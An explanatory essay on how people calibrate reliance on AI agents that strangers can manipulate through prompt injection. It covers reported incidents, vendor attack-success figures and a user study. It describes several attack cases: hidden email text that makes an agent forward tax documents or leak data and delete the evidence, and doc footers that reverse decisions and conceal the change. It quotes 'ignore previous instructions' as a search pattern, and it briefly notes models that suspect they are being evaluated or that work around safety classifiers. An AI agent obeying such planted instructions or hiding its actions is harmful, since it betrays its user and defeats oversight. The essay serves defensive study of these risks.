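# How users calibrate reliance on AI systems that can be manipulated

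## What it means to rely on an agent that strangers can instruct

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions such as reading files, sending email or running commands. Much of the material agents work on comes from strangers, and a stranger can write an email or web page that makes an agent serve the stranger instead of its user. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called a prompt injection, and the injection is indirect when the text is in material the model reads for its user. Users therefore have to decide, often without much thought, how far to rely on a system that mostly works but that someone else can sometimes steer.

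Suppose a user has connected an agent to her mailbox and asks it to summarise the day's unread mail. The software around the model fetches forty messages and places their text in the model's input, after her request. One message, from an address she does not know, contains a paragraph in white letters on a white background telling the assistant to forward the tax documents in her mailbox to an outside address before finishing the summary. The model outputs a search for the documents, then a command to send them. The software carries out both without asking her, because weeks ago she gave the agent the right to send mail and turned off its requests for confirmation. The model then writes a summary that is accurate about the other thirty-nine messages but describes this one as a routine notice. She reads it without learning that her tax documents have been sent.

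The case is invented, but OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) uses a nearly identical one, also involving tax documents, to explain the risk to people who let ChatGPT operate their browser. In June 2025, researchers at the security firm Radware found that the trick worked on a real product. According to Fox News' *AI flaw leaked Gmail data before OpenAI patch*, an email with hidden text made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send Gmail data to an outside server once the user asked it to analyse the inbox. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* documents a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where one crafted email could extract data without anyone clicking anything.

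Attackers have since adopted the technique. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* describes messages that the security company Barracuda analysed in October 2026. They carry a lure for the human reader and a hidden instruction for any AI assistant that summarises the inbox. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

### Why the agent acts on the stranger's text

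Older software had a similar-looking problem, called SQL injection. A visitor to a website could type a fragment of a database command into a field meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers fix this by sending the command and the name to the database separately, so that it can only treat what the visitor typed as a name. David C (2025), a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no such fix is available for language models. He explains that a model receives one run of text and predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from everything before it, so the user's request and the stranger's paragraph are both just earlier text. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

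Developers label each stretch of text to show whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool, and they train models to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how those labels affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped the same passages of web text in each of five labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words were identical under every label, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on that activity.

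Ye and colleagues then applied their classifier to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. With the correct labels, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. The figure was 83 percent with all labels removed and 85 percent with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words. The result depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the label. In a separate set of attacks on agents, Ye and colleagues found that the more strongly a model confused the source of the injected text, the more often the attack worked. An agent can thus give a command in an email the user's authority because it is phrased the way users phrase things.

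The problem is one of authority. The sender of an email can decide what it says but has no right to redefine the user's task. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) makes the same point about web pages and other sources. An attacker needs no access beyond control of such content. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker who cannot change the user's request or the developer's instructions and who controls only part of what the agent's tools return, such as a shared document or a comment on a software project.

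*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that dependable labels would not solve the problem. Its example is an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The difficulty is that the approval is a claim of fact, which may be true. An agent that disregards everything in the email will disregard genuine approvals too, and an agent that takes such claims into account will sometimes act on false ones. The paper therefore argues, informally, that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate requests. This argument depends on the agent having no independent way to check the claim. An agent might often be able to check an approval against the department's own records, and the paper itself calls for better means of verification, but much of what arrives in a mailbox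 has no such record behind it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Psychologists and engineers who study how people depend on fallible machines distinguish trust from reliance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, which with an agent means delegating a task, approving an action, or accepting a result without checking it.

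Trust makes people more likely to rely on an agent, but workload, lack of time and confidence in their own ability also affect whether they do. A user with forty unread messages and a meeting in ten minutes may let her agent handle them even if she doesn't trust it much. Another user may trust the same agent highly but still read every message himself out of habit. Surveys of how much people trust an agent therefore don't measure how much they rely on it.

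Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Reliance is likewise calibrated when it rises and falls with how dependable the system is for the task. Over-reliance is accepting output or actions that a user with the relevant facts would have refused or checked. Under-reliance is declining or redoing work that the agent would have done well. Neither term implies blame. The user with the mailbox over-relied on her agent, although she could not have known it from anything on her screen.

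Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these two faults misuse and disuse. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which become more common when designers overlook how rare the event they want to detect is. If very few of the emails an agent reads contain an injection, even a fairly accurate warning will usually be wrong when it appears, and users will learn to dismiss it.

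Two further distinctions in Lee and See matter more for a manipulable agent than for an autopilot. Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust differs between the parts of a system. For example, a user might trust an agent to find a flight but not to pay for it. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes in the system's capability from moment to moment. The mail agent was dependable for thirty-nine messages and acted against its user on the fortieth. A user whose trust matched the agent's average reliability over months would still trust it far too much during those few seconds. She could not adjust her trust in time without knowing what the fortieth message contained, and she had delegated reading it to the agent.

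Automation bias, the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own looking and thinking, makes matters worse. It produces errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the system did not report it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong recommendation. The mail case is an error of omission, because the user did not look for an outgoing message when the summary mentioned none. Barracuda gives an example that could lead to an error of commission, in which hidden text in an invoice email made the summarising assistant add a false "priority action" to change a supplier's payment details. An employee who acts on that summary wires money to the attacker.

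The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found automation bias in both novices and experts and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. A related problem, complacency in monitoring, appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. This is close to the normal condition of using an agent, since people delegate their mail so they can attend to something else. The review predates language models and covers other kinds of automation and decision aids, so separate evidence is needed on whether the effect is as strong with an agent that converses and explains itself.

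### Where the user decides

A user does not decide once how much to rely on an agent. There are four points at which the decision comes up.

1. What access to grant: which accounts the agent can open, whether it may send as well as read, and how wide a task it receives.
2. Which permission prompts to approve. A permission prompt is a request that the agent's software shows the user before a particular action runs.
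3. When to interrupt an agent that is already at work.
4. Whether to check the result, and against what.

The mail case passed through all four, some only barely. The user had decided on access weeks earlier, when she connected her mailbox and allowed the agent to send mail. She knew nothing then about the message that would arrive, but that decision did more than any later one to determine how much she could lose. OpenAI advises users to keep agents logged out of accounts that a task does not need, and to avoid requests as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". Her request was narrow, which OpenAI says makes attacks harder but does not remove the risk.

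A permission prompt protects users only against the actions that trigger it. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before consequential steps, such as sending an email, and urges users to read those requests carefully. But in the attack that Radware found, the agent attached the stolen data to a web address and opened the address with its own browsing tool, without asking the user to approve anything. Even when prompts do appear, users pay less attention as they see more of them, which is known as approval fatigue, and some switch them off.

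She could in principle have interrupted the agent, but she would have had to be watching in the seconds between the search and the sending, and to realise that summarising today's mail does not require searching through tax documents. She did check the agent's work by reading the summary, but the evidence of the harm was in her sent mail folder.

### How manipulation differs from error

Agents also make mistakes when no attacker is involved. A model may hallucinate, stating something false but plausible, or overreach, taking an action beyond what the user asked for, such as deleting a file it judged to be out of date. Users can learn something from these faults because they tend to recur in the same sorts of task and many of them look wrong. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland.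 Of those who had come across hallucinations, 58 percent said they recognized them by their poor content. This figure somewhat overstates how well users detect hallucinations, since nobody can report one they never noticed.

An attacker, by contrast, chooses when the failure happens. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports an attack in which an instruction hidden in the description of a calendar invitation took effect only when the user asked Google's Gemini assistant a routine question, such as whether she had meetings on Tuesday. Gemini gave a harmless reply, but it also created a calendar event containing a summary of her private meetings, which the attacker could read under many companies' calendar settings. Google has since fixed the flaw. However often the user had asked Gemini about her meetings before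 the invitation arrived, she would have concluded that such questions were safe, and she would have been right only about the answers.

The attacker can also make the output look normal. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* describes a demonstration by the security company Check Point in which ChatGPT fetched a victim's email and passed it to the attacker while answering the victim's question as usual. OpenAI has since closed the route used in the demonstration. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment built around such cases. In one of its scenarios, a mail agent leaks information in an automatic reply and then deletes the reply.

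Sometimes the harm is in output that looks normal. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes test tasks with documents, such as an audit memo, that end in a hidden footer. The footer reverses the document's decision, for instance from reject to accept, and includes an instruction not to mention the change. A user who reads the resulting summary carefully will find nothing wrong with it. To detect the change, she has to open the document, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

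An attack can succeed even if the user soon notices it, because it only has to stay hidden until the agent has completed the action. OpenAI trained a model to search for prompt injections. One injection it found made an agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The agent never wrote the reply, so the user would have noticed soon, but only after the letter had been sent.

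### Four views of the user's part

Researchers and developers disagree about how much users can contribute to safety when strangers can instruct their agents. One view is that users cannot tell when an agent has been manipulated because, as Li and colleagues put it, a person who has delegated a task stops asking whether something is safe and asks whether it is done. Another is that users adjust their reliance sensibly to risk and experience, much as people surveyed by Ryser and colleagues described trusting a model with trivial questions and doubting it on important ones. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a customer service worker whom outsiders will sometimes deceive, which suggests that users should trust it as they would such an employee, within limits that reduce the damage from any one deception. The last view is that software should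 decide in the user's place. David C leans toward this view when he asks designers to constrain an agent's actions with fixed rules that no text can override.

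## How often agents are manipulated, and why a good record can mislead

All four views rest on an assumption about how often strangers turn agents against their users. To match her reliance to the risk, a user would need to know how many of her tasks expose the agent to an injection, what share of those attacks succeed, and how much she loses when one does. Developers now publish detailed figures on attack success rates. Evidence on how often agents encounter injections is thin and comes mostly from public web pages. The size of the loss depends largely on what the user has let the agent access.

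### How often an attack succeeds

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs attacked two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with the same set of prompt injections. Anthropic commissioned the test and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and Anthropic had not seen the scenarios beforehand. An attack counted as a success if it led to an irreversible action that could have harmed a real user, such as sending out sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

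None of the 720 attempts worked against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode, where a separate model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 percent worked with Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, and 19.03 percent worked in Full Access mode, which has no reviewer. Auto-review therefore cut the success rate by roughly 70 percent. Claude's reviewer made much less difference, since only 0.09 percent of attacks worked against the newest Claude models even with permission checks switched off.

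The test has some important limits. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then reused them unchanged, so none of the models in the results faced attacks tailored to it. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to a browser through its own software, so it didn't test the safeguards built into Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

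A model that scores zero can also still have a real failure rate. If all 720 attempts had been independent, a model that fails 0.4 percent of the time would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of scoring zero. But ten runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. If they always had the same result, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and a model that fails 4 percent of the time would have had about the same chance of scoring zero. The failure rate that the test would miss one time in twenty is probably somewhere between those two figures.

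More recent models have faced a larger set of attacks. Gray Swan, a company that holds public contests in attacking AI models, built a benchmark from contest entries that had worked against several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. An attacker with fifteen attempts at a scenario succeeded 1.0 percent of the time, down from 6.5 percent for Fable 5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5 percent within fifteen attempts on a nearly identical set, down from 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies tested with different safeguards switched on, so these results are better evidence of improvement within each company than of a gap between them.

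How a company presents such a result affects how safe it sounds. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 percent of the indirect injections from the company's own automated attacker. About one in 480 therefore got through, and an attacker can usually try more than once. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that the equivalent figures for the previous model measure attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

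How often an agent is manipulated depends on its task, the model it runs on, and where it encounters the injected text. Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came in scenarios where it operated a computer through the screen. The fifteen-attempt rate there was 4.1 percent, against 0.3 percent in coding. The choice of model can matter even more. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) hid commands in the cloud logs that debugging agents read. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran none of the commands word for word, while those running on Llama 3.3 70B ran 86.2 percent. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) put identical instructions in different files of a software project. An agent running on GPT-5.4 obeyed them 2.6 times as often in a README or to-do file as in a code or data file. So a user who changes the model behind her agent, or starts using a coding agent to book travel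 in a browser, is relying on a record from a different model or a different kind of task.

### Attackers who adapt

Most published defences have been tested against static attacks, which are fixed in advance. A real attacker can see what failed and change the attack. Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and independent research supports this. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes a program that rewrites injections using a small number of queries to another model. It raised attack success well above the static level against many of the ten defences tested, though some held up, especially those that constrain the system around the model.

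Defences fail partly because they learn what attacks usually look like. Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) argue in *CoDeL* that models trained on blunt injections learn to recognise the wording, and then miss a malicious aim that an attacker has hidden in a plausible workflow and delayed for several turns. Training on more varied attacks seems to help. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) trains models to judge whether each instruction serves the user's task. In that paper's tests with six adaptive attacks, the attacks succeeded on average 2.92 percent of the time on one model and 3.75 percent on another. These rates are low, but well above the near-zero rates that defences tend to report on static tests.

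Manipulation also succeeds more often when attackers can keep trying. According to figures the news site VentureBeat took from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on the model while it operated a graphical interface without safeguards succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1 percent. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded, even after 200 attempts. If every attempt on the graphical interface had had the same independent 17.8 percent chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others, which the average doesn't show.

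Later models resist attacks better. The agency Digital Applied (2026) cites a success rate of 0.41 percent for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 in browsing succeeded 31.5 percent of the time without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them.

Anthropic describes its adaptive tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios. Real attackers do not know the setup they are targeting, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will notice. This argument is reasonable for an agent that a company has built for its own use. It is weaker for a popular product, because an attacker can subscribe to it, practise without a victim who might notice, and send out only the attack that works.

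A failed attack can also be mistaken for evidence of a strong defence. *RAISED* (2026) reports running an adaptive attacker against a new defence. For most combinations of model and defence, the attacking program never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from and never improved. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. Models may also behave differently outside tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two Claude models released in November said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

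### How often agents meet an attack

A user can learn little from an attack success rate unless she knows how often her agent encounters attacks. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for several thousand phrases like "ignore previous instructions". They checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. Adding two other sources brought the total to about 15,300 injections. About 70 percent of these were in parts of a page that a browser does not display to visitors.

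Few of these instructions look like attempts to steal from anyone. The most common template is an instruction to return random numbers. Many others are meant to keep AI systems away from a site's content, to detect them, or to improve somebody's reputation. When Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing such instructions, the models followed them at most 8 percent of the time, a rate reached by smaller models reading plain text. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent.

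In a study published in April 2026, Google searched the same archive and found pranks, attempts to influence search results and a small number of crude attempts to steal data. It also found that malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes further evidence that the security company Forcepoint published in the same week.

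These figures probably understate the danger. Both large studies began by searching for known phrases, so they would have missed injections written as ordinary business requests, which contain none of those phrases and which Yang and colleagues found hardest to defend against. Google's archive leaves out most social media, and neither study looked at mailboxes or shared documents, so the rate of one page in 124,000 can't be used to estimate how often an agent encounters injections in a company's email. Attackers may also target a person because of who she is, and an average over the whole web is then almost useless for estimating her risk.

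EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, shows that users may be able to do little to stop an attack as it happens, since it worked without the user clicking anything. According to the security blog Hive Security, the attacker's email took effect while Copilot was summarising the mailbox, and the files the attacker could reach included those in OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams, where many companies keep most of their documents. Only restricting Copilot's access beforehand could have limited the loss, and the user's employer had probably set that access when it let one assistant read both outside email and company files.

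### What a clean record is worth

To illustrate what a user can learn from experience, suppose that one task in 1,000 exposes the agent to an attack and that 5 percent of attacks succeed. Then one task in 20,000 goes wrong. A user who delegates ten tasks every working day will delegate 2,000 in 200 working days, and the chance that none of them has gone wrong is (1 − 1/20,000)²⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent.

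If a thousand people use the agent this way, roughly 905 will have no failures and 95 will have at least one. The first group will tend to think the agent is safe and the second that it is dangerous, although they all took the same risk.

The clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. Under a standard rule of thumb, n trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 2,000 tasks, that limit is about one in 670, thirty times the true rate. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in 20,000, she would need about 60,000 clean tasks, which would take 24 years at her pace.

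Or suppose she thinks she is equally likely to have this agent or one that fails ten times as often. The worse agent still has a 37 percent chance of completing 2,000 tasks without a failure. After a clean year, she should put the probability that she has the better agent at about 71 percent, up from 50. Many people would feel far surer than that after a year without trouble.

These figures assume that she notices every failure, but the mail user whose tax documents went out noticed nothing. They also leave out near misses, which people routinely learn from in other risky activities. A driver who brakes just in time learns that the junction is dangerous. In the example, 19 of every 20 attacks fail, and each would be a useful warning if the agent mentioned it. But Guo and colleagues found that agents ignored most failed injections without explicitly rejecting them. A user whose agent has withstood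 two attacks may therefore have the same experience as one whose agent has never been attacked.

### What a check is worth

With the same numbers, if a successful attack costs the user $20,000, the average loss per task is $1.00. A check that catches 15 percent of failures, close to the rate Anthropic measured for people, is then worth $0.15 per task. One that catches 90 percent, close to the rate for Anthropic's automatic reviewer, is worth $0.90. If the user values her time at $60 an hour, a ten-second check costs her about $0.17, which is slightly more than the weaker check is worth and about a fifth of what the stronger one is worth.

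The answer depends heavily on the attack success rate. The table changes only that rate, using one near the best measured, the invented one, and one near that of GPT-5.6 Sol with Full Access.

| Attack success rate | Average loss per task | Value of a check that catches 15% | Value of a check that catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.02 | $0.003 | $0.018 |
| 5% | $1.00 | $0.15 | $0.90 |
| 19% | $3.80 | $0.57 | $3.42 |

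Even a perfect ten-second check isn't worth making at the lowest manipulation rate, but even a poor one is worth making at the highest. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them may therefore be acting reasonably with one model and recklessly with another, even though the prompts may look much the same.

The table also assumes one check per task. If an agent asks for approval ten times in a task and the user spends ten seconds on each request, she spends $1.67 worth of time to avoid an average loss of $1.00, and loses money even if she catches everything. She can come out ahead by checking only the riskiest tasks, and most of the benefit comes from knowing which tasks those are. Suppose all the attacks fall in the one task in twenty where the agent reads material from strangers and can also send data or money. The average loss in those tasks is then $20, so a single check that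 catches only 15 percent of failures is worth $3.00.

Limiting the agent's access reduces risk without taking any of the user's attention. If she keeps the agent out of her payment accounts, and this cuts the possible loss from $20,000 to $2,000, the average loss per task falls to ten cents, which is worth less than ten seconds of her time. But these averages treat a small chance of losing $20,000 as equivalent to a small certain loss. Someone who would be ruined by losing $20,000 may sensibly check more than the averages justify, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to lose on average without it.

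### When attackers respond

Attackers choose how often to attack, whereas the example so far has assumed a fixed rate that doesn't depend on what people do. Google expects attackers to weigh costs against benefits. It thinks attacks will grow because agents have become more capable, and so more valuable as targets, and because attackers can cut costs by using agents of their own.

Suppose the attacker gains everything the victim loses, which is a generous assumption. With a 5 percent success rate and no checks, each injection that reaches an agent earns him $1,000 on average. If users catch 15 percent of failures, he earns $850, and if they catch 90 percent, he earns $100. An attack that costs $200 per target to prepare is therefore profitable in the first two cases but not the third. Good checking can deter attacks as well as stop them, a benefit the simple sums leave out.

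Checking by users does much less to deter cheap attacks. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. At a few cents per inbox, the attack is profitable even if users catch nine failures in ten. The attacker responds to what users do on average, so one careful person barely affects how many injections she receives. But if most people stop checking, attacks become more profitable and the careful person receives more of them too.

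Attackers can also choose which tasks to target. If users learn to check payments closely and approve documentation changes with little scrutiny, an attacker has a reason to use documentation, where Guo and colleagues found that agents are also more obedient. A habit that was sensible when a user formed it can then become a weakness, and she will be slow to learn this from her record. If attacks become ten times as common and one task in 2,000 now goes wrong, she still has a 90 percent chance of completing her next 200 tasks without a failure.

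### What an organisation can see

A company with 500 employees who each delegate 2,000 tasks a year has a million tasks a year to learn from. At the invented rates, it will face about 1,000 attacks, of which about 50 will succeed. That is enough to estimate the failure rate to within about 30 percent. Even if its investigators uncover only one in five of the successful attacks, they will have ten cases to study. After the first case, they can block the attacker's address or withdraw a risky permission for everyone, which protects the other 499 employees.

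Developers can pool far more data. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated its behaviour on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks and counted how often the model misbehaved. Both exercises looked for overreach and similar faults, which occur without any attacker, but they show that pooling can reveal rare failures. They also show that this takes a lot of data. If a model failed once in every 20,000 tasks, 54,000 tasks would contain fewer than three failures on average.

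The advantage is greatest when attackers change their behaviour. The company's employees delegate about 5,000 tasks on an average working day. If the company scans what its agents read, it will find about five attacks a day, including those that fail. If attacks become ten times as common, it will find about fifty, and its security staff can see the change within a day. An individual employee's agent will then encounter an attack every ten working days instead of every hundred, and it will probably ignore most of them without telling her.

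## The view that users cannot tell when an agent has been turned against them

An individual user has no pooled data and sees only what appears on her screen. Li and colleagues argue that this is rarely enough for her to notice an attack. They begin with phishing, in which a stranger emails a person directly to trick her. Most people know about such emails, so an unexpected message from a bank may make them suspicious. A user who hands her inbox to an agent thinks differently. She chose the agent and gave it the job, and she judges its work as a manager would, by whether the job is finished.

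If an attacker manipulates an agent, the false information or harmful action reaches the user through her own agent. Li and colleagues call this agent-mediated deception. They expect it to get past people's usual defences, which are directed at outsiders. Fluent, confident text makes its source seem credible, and people tend to apply the social rules of trust to machines that converse with them. Some security specialists share the concern. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) lists "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" among the ten main security risks of agents and describes polished explanations that led people to approve harmful actions.

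These are reasons why users might not look for an attack. Whether they could find one if they looked is a separate question. The distinction matters in practice because a well-timed reminder might get users to look without making them any better at finding an attack.

### The HAT-Lab experiment

To test their argument, Li and colleagues built HAT-Lab, a set of simulated workplaces where people do ordinary tasks with an agent that the researchers have compromised. They describe their study as the first of its kind at this scale. In a similar earlier study, *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), professional developers, including security experts, worked in a laboratory with coding assistants that suggested insecure code.

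The 303 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Just over half used language models every day, and 119 had technical jobs. Before the experiment, 97 percent said they trusted AI at least moderately to do tasks correctly, and about three quarters said they often checked its output.

Each participant did three of nine scenarios in about 25 minutes. The scenarios used realistic materials, such as a working mail program and a complete software project. A tutorial encouraged participants to concentrate on the task and did not mention the attacks. Five scenarios attacked what the agent reads, three attacked its memory, and one attacked its actions through a false description of a tool. The attacks worked in 98.9 percent of trial runs on GPT-4o, the model behind the agents, so nearly every participant faced a successful attack in every task.

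In one coding scenario, a participant asks the agent how to add a software package to a project. The researchers have placed a fake developer guide among the documents the agent searches. The agent finds the guide, treats it as the project's own, and recommends a harmful package called "deepseek-ai", a name that is easy to mistake for a genuine one. The answer looks like any other answer about packages, so the participant has to look up the package somewhere else to catch the problem.

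In one of the data scenarios, the agent books a medical appointment and then a flight. It learns during the first task that the user has recently had heart surgery, and it writes this in the "special requirements" field of the flight booking without asking. A participant who reads the booking can see the leak. No stranger instructs the agent here, so the scenario tests whether people catch an agent's own error. The mail scenario is closer to the attacks that worry security researchers. The agent follows an instruction in a stranger's email and leaks personal details in a reply. It then deletes both emails, so a participant who searches the mailbox afterwards will find neither.

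Participants saw one of three warnings. The weakest was a disclaimer shown once, at the start. The second was an icon and a short warning beside every response from the agent. The strongest interrupted participants with an alert when the agent produced suspicious output, and they had to acknowledge the alert. Every group had a warning, but only 24 percent of the disclaimer group noticed theirs, so that group's results are probably close to those of people with no warning.

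### How often people noticed

Participants reported something unusual 8.6 percent of the time with the disclaimer, 20.0 percent with the reminder and 25.0 percent with the alert. They described the attack correctly less often, in 2.7 percent of cases with the disclaimer and 17.2 percent with the alert.

Li and colleagues present the 8.6 percent as a share of participants, but the arithmetic only works if it is a share of tasks. Participants noticed something in 47 of 549 tasks with the disclaimer, 36 of 180 with the reminder and 45 of 180 with the alert. The difference matters because each person faced three attacks. Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 participants, or 28 percent, noticed something at least once, while nearly three quarters noticed nothing in any of the three.

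The result that looks worst for users comes from a medical task in which hidden text in a patient's depression questionnaire made the agent report a dangerously high score for someone who was not severely depressed. Participants rated this the most serious of the nine attacks, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3 percent of the time. They could have checked the score by adding up nine answers. Li and colleagues conclude that people know when a task is risky and fail to act on it. That does not follow, because the question about severity in the study's sample questionnaire comes after the task and describes the manipulation. The ratings therefore reflect what people thought of the attack once they had heard about it, and are little evidence of what they knew while working.

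That question should also have made participants more suspicious in two of their three reports, yet detection was still low. If they answered it after each task, they started the second and third tasks knowing that somebody had tampered with the first. If they answered everything at the end, they had just learned about the tampering in the first task when they reported on the other two.

### What counts as noticing

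After each scenario, the questionnaire asked whether the participant had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, so a participant who answered "unsure" every time would have had a perfect score.

An experiment can correct for this by including tasks without an attack. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which a person has to tell a real problem from harmless variation. Measuring that ability requires knowing how often people raise a concern when there is a problem and how often they raise one when there isn't. If participants would also have answered "yes" or "unsure" after 8 percent of clean tasks, 8.6 percent would be almost no evidence of detection, but if they would have done so after only 1 percent, most of the reports would probably reflect real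 detection.

HAT-Lab supplies only the first number. The researchers ran the agents without attacks to compare models, but every task they gave participants contained an attack. Other studies have included harmless material. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, mixed phishing emails with genuine ones to count how many genuine emails were wrongly rejected. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 10 of an assistant's 28 turns are manipulative.

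HAT-Lab's results hint that some people who noticed something felt only a vague unease. In one scenario, hidden text in a job advertisement made the agent write "Universität" for "University" in an English cover letter, where any reader could see it. With the disclaimer, people reported something unusual 6.3 percent of the time in that task and 9.3 percent of the time in the mail task, where the agent had deleted the evidence. Each figure probably rests on only four or five reports, so the difference means little. But if people had mainly been responding to visible evidence, they should have reported something unusual much more often in the cover letter task.

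Correct identification is a stricter measure, and probably too strict. Someone who notices a wrong price has, for practical purposes, caught the attack, even if she doesn't work out that an attacker changed a tool's description. The true detection rate with the disclaimer is therefore probably between 2.7 and 8.6 percent.

Because the study had no clean tasks, it could not measure false alarms. Subtracting them could only lower the detection rate, so the finding that people missed most attacks stands. The comparison between warnings is less certain, since a stronger warning may make people answer "unsure" more often whether or not anything is wrong. Correct descriptions rose from 2.7 to 17.2 percent, which suggests that the alert did more than make people unsure, unless the alert itself revealed the answer.

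People may also do better outside the laboratory. Participants were handling a fictional person's mail, knew none of the correspondents, and lost nothing if the agent leaked the messages. A user working in her own inbox might recognise that a reply is odd or that her usual taxi fare has gone up. It is hard to say how much this familiarity would help, and it would not help with a message the agent had already deleted.

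### When warnings helped

The effect of the alert varied widely between tasks. In the cover letter task, the share of users who noticed rose from 6.3 percent with the disclaimer to 40 percent with the alert. In a web search task, where a malicious page made the agent invent citations, it rose from 9.8 to 50 percent. It rose much less in the mail task, from 9.3 to 15 percent, and in a travel task where the agent added ten dollars to a competitor's fare, from 7.9 to 15 percent.

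Li and colleagues attribute these differences to the effort of checking. A reader can look over a letter or open a citation in a few seconds, but comparing fares or tracing an agent's messages takes longer. The sample is small, with about 20 people in the alert group for each task. However, the same people did the cover letter and travel tasks, and another set did the search and mail tasks, so each set faced one attack that was easy to check and one that was hard. Together, they noticed about 18 of 40 easy-to-check attacks and 6 of 40 hard-to-check ones, a gap too wide to attribute to chance or to different participants. Effort may not be the right explanation for the mail task, because a careful person would have had little left to check.

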